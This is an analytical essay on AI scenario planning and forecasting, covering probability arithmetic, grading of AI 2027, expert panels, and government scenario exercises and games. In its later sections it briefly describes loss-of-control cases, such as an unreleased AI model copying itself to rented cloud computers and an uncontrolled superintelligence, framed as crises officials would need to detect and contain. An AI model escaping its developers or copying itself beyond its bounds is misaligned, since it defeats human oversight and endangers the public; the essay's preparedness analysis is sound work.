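A scenario comes true as written only if every event in it happens. If a scenario has ten events, and each has an 80% chance of happening given that the earlier ones did, the probability of the whole scenario is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With a 90% chance for each event, it is about 35%. Adding an event can never raise the probability, because the longer scenario comes true only if the shorter one does too.

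People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader event that includes it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that Washington and Moscow would then suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, although the event was narrower. The invasion provided a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine. Scenario writers include such reasons on purpose, because a scenario has to explain how its events come about.

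Still, the arithmetic isn't a good reason to dismiss a scenario's outcome. The 11% applies to one exact route, and other routes may lead to the same outcome. If one detailed route to AI automating AI research by 2028 had an 11% chance, and 20 other separate routes had a 2% chance each, the total would be 51%. *AI 2027* acknowledges that being concrete meant depicting "one of many possible futures."

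Two scenarios that branch from a common history can happen only if that history does, so together they may cover little of the future. If the shared history has an 11% chance and the endings then split 60 to 40, the endings have chances of 6.6% and 4.4%. The first ending is more likely than the second, but there is an 89% chance that neither happens.

### What experiments show about scenario exercises

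In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, who studies the accuracy of expert predictions, describes testing scenario exercises on specialists. He asked them about the futures of Canada and Japan, first in broad terms and then through more detailed scenarios. As they worked through the details, they raised their probabilities until those for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts were otherwise the better forecasters, but the exercise distorted their estimates the most because they were good at imagining how each scenario could come true.

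An analyst might put the chance of a major AI disaster by 2030 at 30%. Asked separately about disasters caused by a cyberattack, an engineered virus, a failed power grid and a system that escapes its developers, the same analyst might give each one 15%, for a total of 60%. Just two vivid scenarios can also inflate the total if a reader finds each of them 60% likely. Making the probabilities add up to 100%, with a share for "neither," corrects the total but doesn't show which estimate was too high.

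Most other research on scenarios has measured whether participants liked them or changed their minds. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, Thomas Scherer's review of more than 100 books and articles, finds strong evidence that people can learn to forecast better but little evidence that scenario work improves policy. In one forecasting study, untrained people were 36% more accurate than random guessing, and people with an hour of training were 41% more accurate than random guessing. In another, forecasters who compared a situation with past cases in a structured way were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for those who didn't.

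The studies that found benefits from scenarios and similar methods are weaker. One compared 70 firms' planning for the future in 2008 with their profitability in 2015. Firms that did about as much of this work as they needed averaged 16% profitability, while those that did too little or too much averaged 10%. But nobody assigned the firms to a planning method, so the result may only show that well-managed companies are better at both planning and making money. A case study of a Scotch whisky maker found that scenario workshops helped its managers give up assumptions that had served them badly.

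In infrastructure workshops, participants changed their opinions of particular investments according to how useful those investments were in the scenario they had discussed. This shows that scenarios influence people, but a misleading scenario could influence them too. A year after a workshop in Mali on the future of local farming, 92% of participants agreed that it had helped them build relationships and 62% credited it with new behavior. The researchers could not be sure that the workshop had caused the changes, and they found no obvious effect on policy. Participants in a 1997 exercise on New Zealand's health system said 20 years later that everyone had quickly forgotten the scenarios.

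fp21 points out that some of the researchers also sell these methods as consultants. But accurate forecasts have not clearly improved policy either. After a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies, scholars found virtually no evidence that analysts had used even the most accurate forecasts in their reports. One study does support a common reason for writing a grim scenario. It found that decision-makers were more likely to avoid the worst outcomes when the analysis they received emphasized worst cases rather than the most likely ones.

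The *RAHS book* (2008), about the Singapore government's program for spotting emerging risks, reports that scenario planning did not help officials anticipate the September 11 attacks or the SARS epidemic. It also warns that people who rely too heavily on scenarios may come to expect events to unfold as written.

### Using forecasts to structure scenarios

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios and rates the signals that could be used to do this. The ratings reflect how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurately they predict a date. The review gives high ratings to growth in computing power, capital investment and the general shift of forecasts toward earlier dates. It gives a medium rating to the continued improvement of AI with more computing power and data, and low ratings to specific arrival dates and predictions about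 the economy.

A writer could turn this ranking into a pair of scenarios with the same growth in computing power but different assumptions about what AI systems can do with it. The dates would then follow from those assumptions instead of defining the scenarios.

Sarma and colleagues argue that planners who prepare for several futures still benefit from better forecasting, because it helps them decide what to watch and when to reconsider. Some investments, such as government expertise in testing AI systems, are worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, but others make sense only on a particular schedule. For example, a government that plans to wait and see before retraining workers is assuming that it will have years to react, and it needs to know early if that assumption is wrong.

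RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* similarly presents forecasting as something intelligence analysts can add to scenario planning and their other established techniques, not as a replacement for them.

### Integrated strategic forecasting

RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus have combined the two approaches in a method they call integrated strategic forecasting. It has five steps:

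1. The project's managers and the officials who will use the results agree on the topic, the goals and the period to cover.
2. Subject experts write scenarios in the usual way. They then break each one down into drivers, smaller drivers that influence those, and signals that people could observe. They turn the signals into questions that have a clear answer by a set date, and keep those with the highest value of information, meaning those whose answers would most help someone make a decision.
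3. They arrange the questions on a map that connects each one to its signal and driver.
4. Forecasters answer the questions, and the team feeds their probabilities and reasons back into the scenarios. If an answer contradicts a key assumption, the team revises the scenario.
5. The team briefs policymakers and starts again, ideally in time with the government's planning cycle.

The method gives officials a story they can discuss and probabilities that someone can score later. Choosing signals still requires judgment. If experts overlook a driver in the second step, they will not ask questions about it, and even accurate forecasts can then fail to warn anyone of its effects.

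There is also little evidence yet on whether the combination leads to better decisions. Tracking depends on forecasters updating their answers for years, and RAND has closed the forecasting program that developed the method. Several thousand people had contributed forecasts to it, and its website is now a read-only archive.

### How far one signpost should move belief

A question from the map can change a scenario's probability, as two scenarios based on growth rates from the last section show. In "Fast," the task horizon keeps doubling every four months and AI systems reach month-long tasks in May 2027. In "Slow," the doubling time returns to 207 days and they reach month-long tasks in April 2028. The driver is the speed of AI progress, the signal is success on longer software tasks, and the question is whether METR will report a 50% task horizon of at least 167 hours by the end of 2027.

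Suppose an analyst starts with a 40% chance of Fast and a 60% chance of Slow. If Fast is true, the analyst gives the METR report an 80% chance, because METR might lack suitable tasks or publish late. If Slow is true, the chance is 20%, because METR's estimates have wide margins of error and one could come out too high. Bayes' rule gives the chance of Fast after the report appears:

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44, or about 73%.

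If the year ends without such a report, the chance of Fast falls to 0.08 / 0.56, or about 14%. The analyst should write down both numbers in advance. Otherwise, they may be tempted to count the report as proof of Fast and explain its absence as a delay at METR.

The size of the update depends on how much more likely the observation is in one scenario than in the other. Here the ratio is four to one. Suppose we instead ask whether some company will claim by the end of 2027 that its AI can do month-long projects. Companies like to make such claims, so the chance might be 90% in Fast and 75% in Slow. A claim would then raise the probability of Fast from 40% to only 44%, and if no company made the claim, the probability would fall to 21%.

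Forecasters can also use these figures to choose between questions. If a government would begin emergency planning once the probability of Fast passed 50%, the METR report could trigger that decision but the company's claim could not. The question about the claim is therefore of no use for that decision, even though its answer provides some information.

The calculation so far assumes that one of the two scenarios must be true, which is almost never the case. An analyst could instead start with 30% for Fast, 45% for Slow and 25% for neither, and give the report a 50% chance if neither is true. After the report, Fast has a 53% chance, Slow 20% and neither 27%. The odds of Fast relative to Slow still rise by a factor of four, but the analyst is much less confident in Fast than in the two-scenario calculation. Analysts can also become overconfident by counting the same evidence twice, for example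 by treating two organizations' tests of the same model on similar tasks as independent signposts.

The same rule applies to a disagreement from November 2026. After METR reported on the pace of research at Anthropic, Kokotajlo wrote that the "intelligence explosion" would apparently come in 2027 "after all," according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had described his group's dates as slightly earlier but not much changed. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of such revisions but thought many people should have made them months before. He asked what they had expected METR to report from inside Anthropic.

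If an analyst was already 90% sure of seeing a result, seeing it can multiply a scenario's probability by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so a 40% chance could rise to 44% at most. The report could still reasonably persuade someone who had suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, because METR's staff had seen internal data. It would have been more persuasive without Anthropic's redactions.

### Why a conditional forecast may not measure a policy's effect

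Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask more conditional questions, such as how AI progress would change under different investment or diplomatic policies. A typical question has the form "If the government adopts policy X, what is the chance of Y by 2030?" Subtracting the chance of Y if the government does not adopt X can give officials a wrong estimate of X's effect, because the circumstances that lead a government to adopt a policy may also affect the outcome.

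For example, suppose a government is considering licenses for large AI training runs, and forecasters think the world may turn out to be dangerous or calm, with equal chances. Licensing lowers the chance of a serious accident in both cases:

| | Chance of licensing | Accident with licensing | Accident without licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous world | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Calm world | 20% | 5% | 10% |

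If the government adopts licensing, there is an 80% chance that the world is dangerous, because danger usually prompts the law. With licensing, the chance of an accident is 40% in a dangerous world and 5% in a calm one, so the overall chance is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5%, or 33%. If the government doesn't adopt licensing, there is an 80% chance that the world is calm. The chance of an accident is then 60% in a dangerous world and 10% in a calm one, so the overall chance is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%, or 20%. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but a reader who subtracts one from the other will wrongly conclude that licensing makes accidents more likely. If dangerous and calm worlds were equally likely in both cases, the chance of an accident would be 22.5% with licensing and 35% without it.

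Paired scenarios can avoid this error because their writers can set both scenarios in the dangerous world and change only the law. Forecasters can do something similar by adding conditions to the question, for instance by asking what will happen if the government adopts licensing and no major accident has occurred by June 2027. But each added condition narrows the question, and forecasters have to cancel a question if its conditions aren't met. They can therefore score only their answer for the policy the government chose.

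### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also affect the outcome by becoming known. Optimistic forecasts about AI attract money and talent, which may speed up its development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. Sarma and colleagues compare this to Moore's law, which began as an observation about the growing number of components on a chip. The semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for planning, and companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't match its pace. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy."

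An AI scenario could help bring about the events it describes. A company that reads that its rivals will automate their research in 2027 may hurry to do so first. This is a particular danger for a pair in which one country wins a race, because readers in both countries may treat the race as settled and act accordingly.

A warning can prevent what it predicts. Suppose forecasters give a 40% chance that hackers will steal a leading AI model by 2028, the government pays for better security, and the chance falls to 15%. If no theft happens, the forecast will look too pessimistic, though it may have been right when they made it. Forecasters can reduce this confusion by stating whether their probabilities allow for the response to their own warning. Zvi does this to some extent when he notes that his dates would move later if companies or governments agreed to limit the pace of AI.

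Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies have overlapping social networks, so their errors may go in the same direction. Mother Jones calls the field a small world, noting that two of its most alarmed voices, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, are married. The RAND review thanks both Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback. If several of these people change their forecast dates at once, that is weaker evidence than if they had formed their opinions independently.

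### "What 2026 looks like"

Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 looks like", a year-by-year scenario of AI development, in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He predicted that chatbots would spread, that models would reason through problems in writing, and that giving a model more computing power while it answers would improve its results. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that a reader who overlooked the date could take the scenario for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years.

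Some of Kokotajlo's predictions were wrong. He expected AI propaganda to have much more influence than it seems to have had. He also predicted that in 2025 AI would match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game that depends on negotiation, but Meta's Cicero was beating most human players by late 2022.

The success is impressive, but Alexander is a friendly judge, since he worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. People also remember this scenario because it did well. Many others wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and somebody was likely to get a good deal right. Judging how much credit Kokotajlo deserves would require comparing his scenario with forecasts that well-informed people made at the same time, but few of them wrote anything as specific.

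### How the *AI 2027* writers graded themselves

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the most detailed check of any AI scenario so far. The writers scored the numerical predictions with a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. They concluded that progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they moved the figure closer to 75%.

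The predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The writers expected the leading company to be worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication, but OpenAI didn't reach that valuation until October, about a third of the predicted speed. They also expected scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score they counted was 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as expected.

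The total depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, and most of those were on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%. The writers preferred to average by category, so that computing power counted only once, which gave 58% to 66%. They explain that the greater uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. That is a good reason, and the method also gave their predictions a less favorable result.

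The multiplier shifts the forecast dates. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and puts its rapid takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, between January and December 2027, which is about months 21 to 33 after publication. At 65% of the pace, these become months 32 and 51, so the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it runs from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. When the writers allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, their range at the 65% pace moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A single multiplier is crude because it gives a delay in a company's valuation much the same weight as a delay in its research.

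Some grades also depended on the grading rule. METR's task horizon at an 80% success rate grew 1.04 times as fast as a central path in the model behind *AI 2027*, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published curve, which contained an error. The writers reported both figures, but a reader who had seen only the published curve could fairly insist on the lower one.

Their harshest grade, 17%, was for the forecast of how much AI speeds up research on AI software. One of the graders explained in an exchange on the newsletter Second Thoughts that the grade was so low mostly because the group had since lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025. They had written the scenario before METR published an experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year. AI Futures Project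 thinks this arguably made the grade too harsh, since AI did become more helpful during 2025, but the scenario had forecast a level as well as a rate of growth, and the level was wrong.

Outside graders can score the same prediction differently. *Checking in on AI-2027* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82% on SWE-bench Verified in September 2025, and calls this remarkably close to the forecast of 85%. By that count, 77% of the predicted gain had occurred, though a little late. Graders probably disagree because companies often publish one score for a single attempt and a higher one for the best of several attempts. The original prediction did not specify which kind of score would count.

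The qualitative predictions are harder to grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the forecasters judge most of theirs to be on schedule, including the claim that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. They concede that one passage, about companies training models to follow a written set of principles, was already true when they published it. The scenario also predicted no incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The forecasters list a possible counterexample, the episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler," but don't give a firm verdict. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

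The most important difference for comparing scenarios may be in the race between companies. The writers now estimate that the leading company is at most two months ahead, a smaller lead than OpenBrain has in *AI 2027*. Their 2026 follow-up has closer rivals, so it starts from a more realistic position. A pair of scenarios with an inaccurate starting point can still be used to compare two decisions, but an official should be less willing to act on the result.

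The same LessWrong discussion quotes Alexander on an older forecast, Cotra's *Biological Anchors*. Cotra's estimates of company spending and computing power per dollar were close, but she assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, an annual gain of 30% multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and a gain of 200% multiplies it by 243, so this one error outweighed the inputs she got right. A scenario may similarly get most details right and still mislead if it is wrong about the driver that determines the rest.

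### Surveys and expert panels

Other forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, the opposite error from *AI 2027*. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of events. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow.

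The results also depend on what the questions measure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey in which people predicted test scores and company revenues for the end of 2025. Respondents expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the actual score was 81%. Yet they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Naam's complaint that AI's performance on real research lags behind the forecasts is therefore compatible with Todd's finding, because they are grading different predictions.

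Some of the clearest cases of underestimated AI progress come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Across four AI milestones, including this one, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and superforecasters about 10%. These results suggest that superforecasters' habit of expecting little change, which works well in geopolitics, led them to underestimate AI progress. But four questions about one rapidly improving technology don't show that superforecasters are poor at forecasting in general.

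The institute has since set up a standing panel of several hundred experts and asked them about three scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid one, it outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. In the panel's first survey, experts on average gave the rapid scenario a probability of about 23% and the slow one about 28%, which leaves roughly half for the moderate scenario between them.

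To make such broad stories checkable, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. That question will have a definite answer, but a forecast of the share is not quite a probability. An expert could answer 23% because they are sure that about 23% of the panel will choose a scenario, or because they see a 23% chance that everyone will. An official deciding whether to prepare for rapid progress would need to know which the experts meant.

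Writers can reduce later arguments about grades by publishing the grading rules first. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. The clear miss was the prediction that open-source models would fade, which according to the scorecard is important for the essay's argument about geopolitics.

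The checks so far cover only a year or two of progress, and most of the events that separate the two endings of *AI 2027* come later.

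## Where governance responses enter a scenario

Most of the predictions that forecasters have graded so far concern what AI can do or how much companies earn. Governance is harder to write into a scenario, because some of the readers may be the officials who will decide what happens. Writers handle this in three ways. They can leave policy out, so that officials can test their own ideas against the scenario. They can make policy the reason the scenarios diverge. Or they can end the scenario at a crisis and let players in a game decide what to do next.

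### Leaving policy out

The UK Government Office for Science left UK government intervention out of its AI scenarios for 2030 so that a department can add its own policy and see how it would perform. For example, a retraining program that copes with the limited job losses in the Slow Burn scenario might be far too small for Transformation Economy. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists other exercises the office suggests. A team can ask what it would have to monitor to know which scenario is unfolding, or it can choose a scenario it would like and work backward from 2030 to the steps that lead there.

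*If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026) follows the same order for the US budget. Taxes on labor provide two-thirds of federal revenue, so the RAND brief first describes how AI might displace workers and then looks for changes to the tax code that would stabilize revenue. This order lets a reader compare several tax changes against the same loss of jobs.

This design makes the future look bleak. The British office's first set, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, explains that all its scenarios are "challenging" because they leave out government interventions. The 2026 set lists among its key findings that AI could cause serious and potentially existential harm without government intervention. That may well be true, but the scenarios can't show how much of the harm intervention would prevent, because none of them includes intervention by the UK.

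The exclusion also covers only one government. Global cooperation is one of the drivers in the British scenarios, and in Augmented Growth allied countries agree on shared safety standards. Britain is presumably one of them, so a department using this scenario to test British support for international standards would be testing something the scenario already assumes.

Another limit is that the scenario stays fixed while the official tests a policy in it. Suppose the Treasury tests an automation tax in Transformation Economy, where adoption has the highest possible score. The tax would probably slow adoption, and the scenario would then no longer describe the world in which the tax operates. The test can show that a policy fails under certain conditions, but someone still has to estimate how far the policy would change those conditions.

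### Making policy the driver

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) takes the opposite approach, with four scenarios that differ in how governments respond. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if developers built it soon.

In "Off Switch and Halt," countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use them. In "US National Project," the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. In "Light-Touch," roughly the present arrangement continues, with private companies and little regulation. In "Threat of Sabotage," countries hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to damage them. Barnett and Scher rate each path on four risks, the last of which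 is lock-in, where the world gets stuck with harmful conditions such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The table shows trade-offs that a scenario set without policies would omit. A national project reduces misuse compared with Light-Touch, because fewer people can access the most capable models, but it raises the risks of war and lock-in.

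However, the ratings come from Barnett and Scher's own analysis, and they depend on how hard it is to control very capable AI. A reader who thinks developers will solve that problem would rate loss of control low in every row, and the main advantage of a halt would disappear.

The low ratings for a halt also seem to assume that countries manage to carry it out. Barnett and Scher call a halt difficult to implement, but they list this separately from the risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 5% under a working halt and 40% under light regulation, and that an attempt at a halt succeeds 30% of the time. If a failed attempt returns the world to light regulation, trying for a halt gives a 29.5% chance of catastrophe, which is lower than 40% but far above 5%. If a failed attempt leaves countries more hostile and raises the chance to 60%, the total is 43.5%, which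 is worse than not trying. An official choosing a policy needs to know the risk of attempting it, but a scenario named after a policy usually describes only what happens if it succeeds.

Barnett and Scher consider Light-Touch untenable because they expect governments to step in once AI matters enough to their armies and economies. Their diagram also shows how one path can lead to another, so the four paths aren't really alternatives over the whole period. They use the paths mainly to organize about 400 research questions, which doesn't require the scenarios to form strict pairs.

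### Canada's security scenarios

Canadian officials tried a mixture of these designs. On March 26, 2025, about 30 people from the security services, AI research and industry met in Ottawa for a workshop run by the government's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, which CIGI published in 2026, combine five rates of progress, two levels of human control over AI, and three possible numbers of leading developers. This gives 30 combinations, from which they chose five for 2030:

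- In "AI Stall," AI is hardly more capable than in 2026 but more reliable. Governments promote adoption and strengthen their cyber defenses.
- In "Precarious Precipice," AI does many tasks better than people but has not reached AGI. Governments manage the disruption and coordinate regulation.
- In "Hypercompetition," two or more rivals each control a superintelligence, and countries cooperate to avoid war.
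- In "Hyperpower," only one actor controls a superintelligence, and countries cooperate to make sure it serves humanity.
- In "Rogue ASI" (artificial superintelligence), nobody controls it. The proposed response is to prevent anyone from building such a system.

Hypercompetition and Hyperpower are nearly a strict pair, since they have the same capability and level of control but differ in the number of actors. But policy partly determines the number of actors. Cass-Beggs and da Mota note that governments can increase it through antitrust law or open models and reduce it by merging companies into a national project. Governance therefore affects the number of actors before the scenarios begin and then appears again as a list of responses.

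Progress in Precarious Precipice slows for technical reasons. In two footnotes, Cass-Beggs and da Mota point out that governments could also impose the same limit by banning AGI until it is safe. They think this version would be hard to maintain but could be very prosperous and much less precarious, because nobody would have to fear a sudden breakthrough. Writing out both versions would give officials the comparison that would help them most, a pair of scenarios with equal capability and different policies.

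Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence because the workshop chose to focus on extreme and neglected risks. It also left out the case in which AI reaches human level by 2030 and stays there, on the grounds that superintelligence would follow almost immediately. If that step took several years instead, new laws and treaties might have their best chance to work during those years, which none of the five scenarios covers.

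### What players' choices are evidence of

In a scenario game, the players devise the governance responses to a crisis that the writers have created. In RAND's Infinite Potential series, players take the roles of senior officials soon after an AI emergency begins. RAND held 17 of these games in Europe or with European scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026. In each, advances in AI had outpaced governance, and players had to propose immediate and longer-term responses. The resulting report collects the problems players identified and the capabilities and response plans they thought Europe would need.

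*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026) summarizes 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. One scenario was an economic crisis, and the other concerned business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers too fast for the existing safety net. The recommendations include fiscal measures that take effect when job losses reach set thresholds.

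RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* also covers 26 games, played between June 2025 and February 2026. Its five scenarios include one about business and civil society and one about European energy. The three reports may therefore count some of the same games, so adding their totals to get 69 would probably overstate the evidence.

These games are good at revealing gaps. In the seven games of RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China exploited American anger about AI and lost jobs, then attacked AI infrastructure. Players struggled to decide quickly enough who was responsible and how to respond. If experienced people can't find the agency or legal power they need in a two-hour exercise, that is fair evidence that the arrangements are unclear.

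Players' choices are weaker evidence of what governments would do. A player doesn't face voters or lose a job over a bad decision, and the actual president may think quite differently from a former official. Players' choices also partly reflect the beliefs they held before the game. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players' advice on how the US should respond to another country's AGI depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who believed that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

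The games also can't show that a proposed measure would work, because nobody carries it out, or that the crisis is likely, because RAND wrote it. Rich Girven, who works on the series at RAND, presents it as a way to bring structured feedback to a policy field that is still largely speculative. This aim is reasonable and doesn't require the players to predict anything. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a more ambitious game, in which players lead countries through the development of AGI. Its designers hope to learn how nations might behave, and what they can learn depends more on whether players behave like leaders.

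Players facing different crises made some similar requests. Those in Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, stronger infrastructure and a detailed plan before the crisis. Those in Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, where the threat was biological, wanted early warning and better intelligence. Some of this similarity may come from the format, since people who have just spent two hours in a simulated disaster will naturally ask for more warning.

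RAND could get stronger evidence by pairing the games. Half the groups could play a crisis with the government as it is, and the other half could play the same crisis with, for example, a team for tracing attacks already in place. If the groups with the team decided much sooner in enough games, that would suggest the team was worth having.

### Choosing a policy without agreed odds

Scenarios and games leave an official with several possible futures and no agreed odds. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out at RAND in 2003, is a method for choosing a policy in this position. Analysts test a proposed policy against many possible futures, usually in a computer model. They look for the conditions under which it fails, change the policy to deal with them, and test it again. They want a policy that does acceptably well in most futures, even if another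 would do better in the most likely one.

Analysts can compare policies by their regret, which is the difference between the loss a policy causes in a given future and the smallest loss that any available policy would have caused there. In the loss table from the section on pairs, light rules cost 10 if progress is slow and 90 if it is fast, while strict rules cost 20 and 50. The regrets are:

| | Light rules | Strict rules |
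|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0 | 10 |
| Fast progress | 40 | 0 |
| Greatest regret | 40 | 10 |

The minimax regret rule selects the policy whose greatest regret is smallest, in this case strict rules. It needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive when experts disagree. But an official who thinks fast progress is only 10% likely, below the 20% threshold worked out earlier, may object. At that probability, light rules have an expected loss of 18 and strict rules 23, yet the minimax rule still selects strict rules.

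The decision rule's result also depends on the loss from unnecessary caution. If strict rules caused a loss of 60 in the slow world instead of 20, their regret there would be 50, and the decision rule would favor light rules however likely fast progress was. Many AI scenarios include little information about this loss.

In *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, the blogger frederike criticizes the scenario *Europe 2031* for leaving out what happens if Europe acts on a danger that turns out to be unreal. The scenario describes in detail how Europe ignores the danger, fails to secure its position in AI, and ends up poor and politically irrelevant. Its proposed remedy includes a wartime-scale program of data centers, built with American cloud companies in return for access to the best models. If the danger proved unreal, Europe would have spent billions and become more dependent on three American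 companies.

Economists can at least try to estimate the regret from strict rules in a world where AI agents would have been safe. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a "Tool World," where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World," where it also works autonomously. On average, giving up autonomous agents until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought benefits outside the model, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is 6% to 14% of a year's GDP annually. This is a rough measure of the regret from strict rules, but a decision also requires an estimate of the regret from light rules in a world where agents are unsafe.

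### From scenarios to a list of capabilities

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) try to help officials decide what to buy and whom to hire, with a method that defense planners already use. They ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, rather than preparing for the most likely one. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for people spreading a disease without symptoms, which is how COVID-19 often spread.

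In one possible scenario, an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and whether that agency could legally order the cloud company to shut the computers down, even if they don't know how likely the scenario is.

The first of the method's three stages is to build a library of scenarios covering four threats: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyber attacks. For each threat, the team chose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. One scenario per combination would make 32, but the finished library has 28.

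Next, raters judge each government capability against each scenario. The team lists 65 capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as containing computing power or deployed models. Raters decide whether the capability meets a need in the scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.

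Finally, the government applies a decision rule. It might choose capabilities that help in the most scenarios without serious side effects, only those that could stop a crisis outright, or those that matter in the worst cases. Because the ratings aren't combined into one score, officials can change the rule without redoing them.

The team has tried this on only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each, and it treats the results as illustrations. Twelve of the 13 usually required preparation before the crisis. Getting institutions to act quickly and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under every rule except the one that counts only decisive measures. Under that rule, getting institutions to act quickly qualified in 4% of the 28 scenarios (about one), while containing deployment qualified in 32% (about nine).

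In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute. If that is right, a government with 11 of those 12 might still fail, and buying them one at a time would bring little benefit until it had all 12. This would be important for budgeting, but it rests on a few judgments about things no government has ever done.

Mengesha and colleagues call the first rule "no-regret," using "regret" in a different sense from the table above. A capability passes if it helps and doesn't backfire badly, even if the same money would have done more elsewhere. A finance ministry would have to compare other uses of the money separately.

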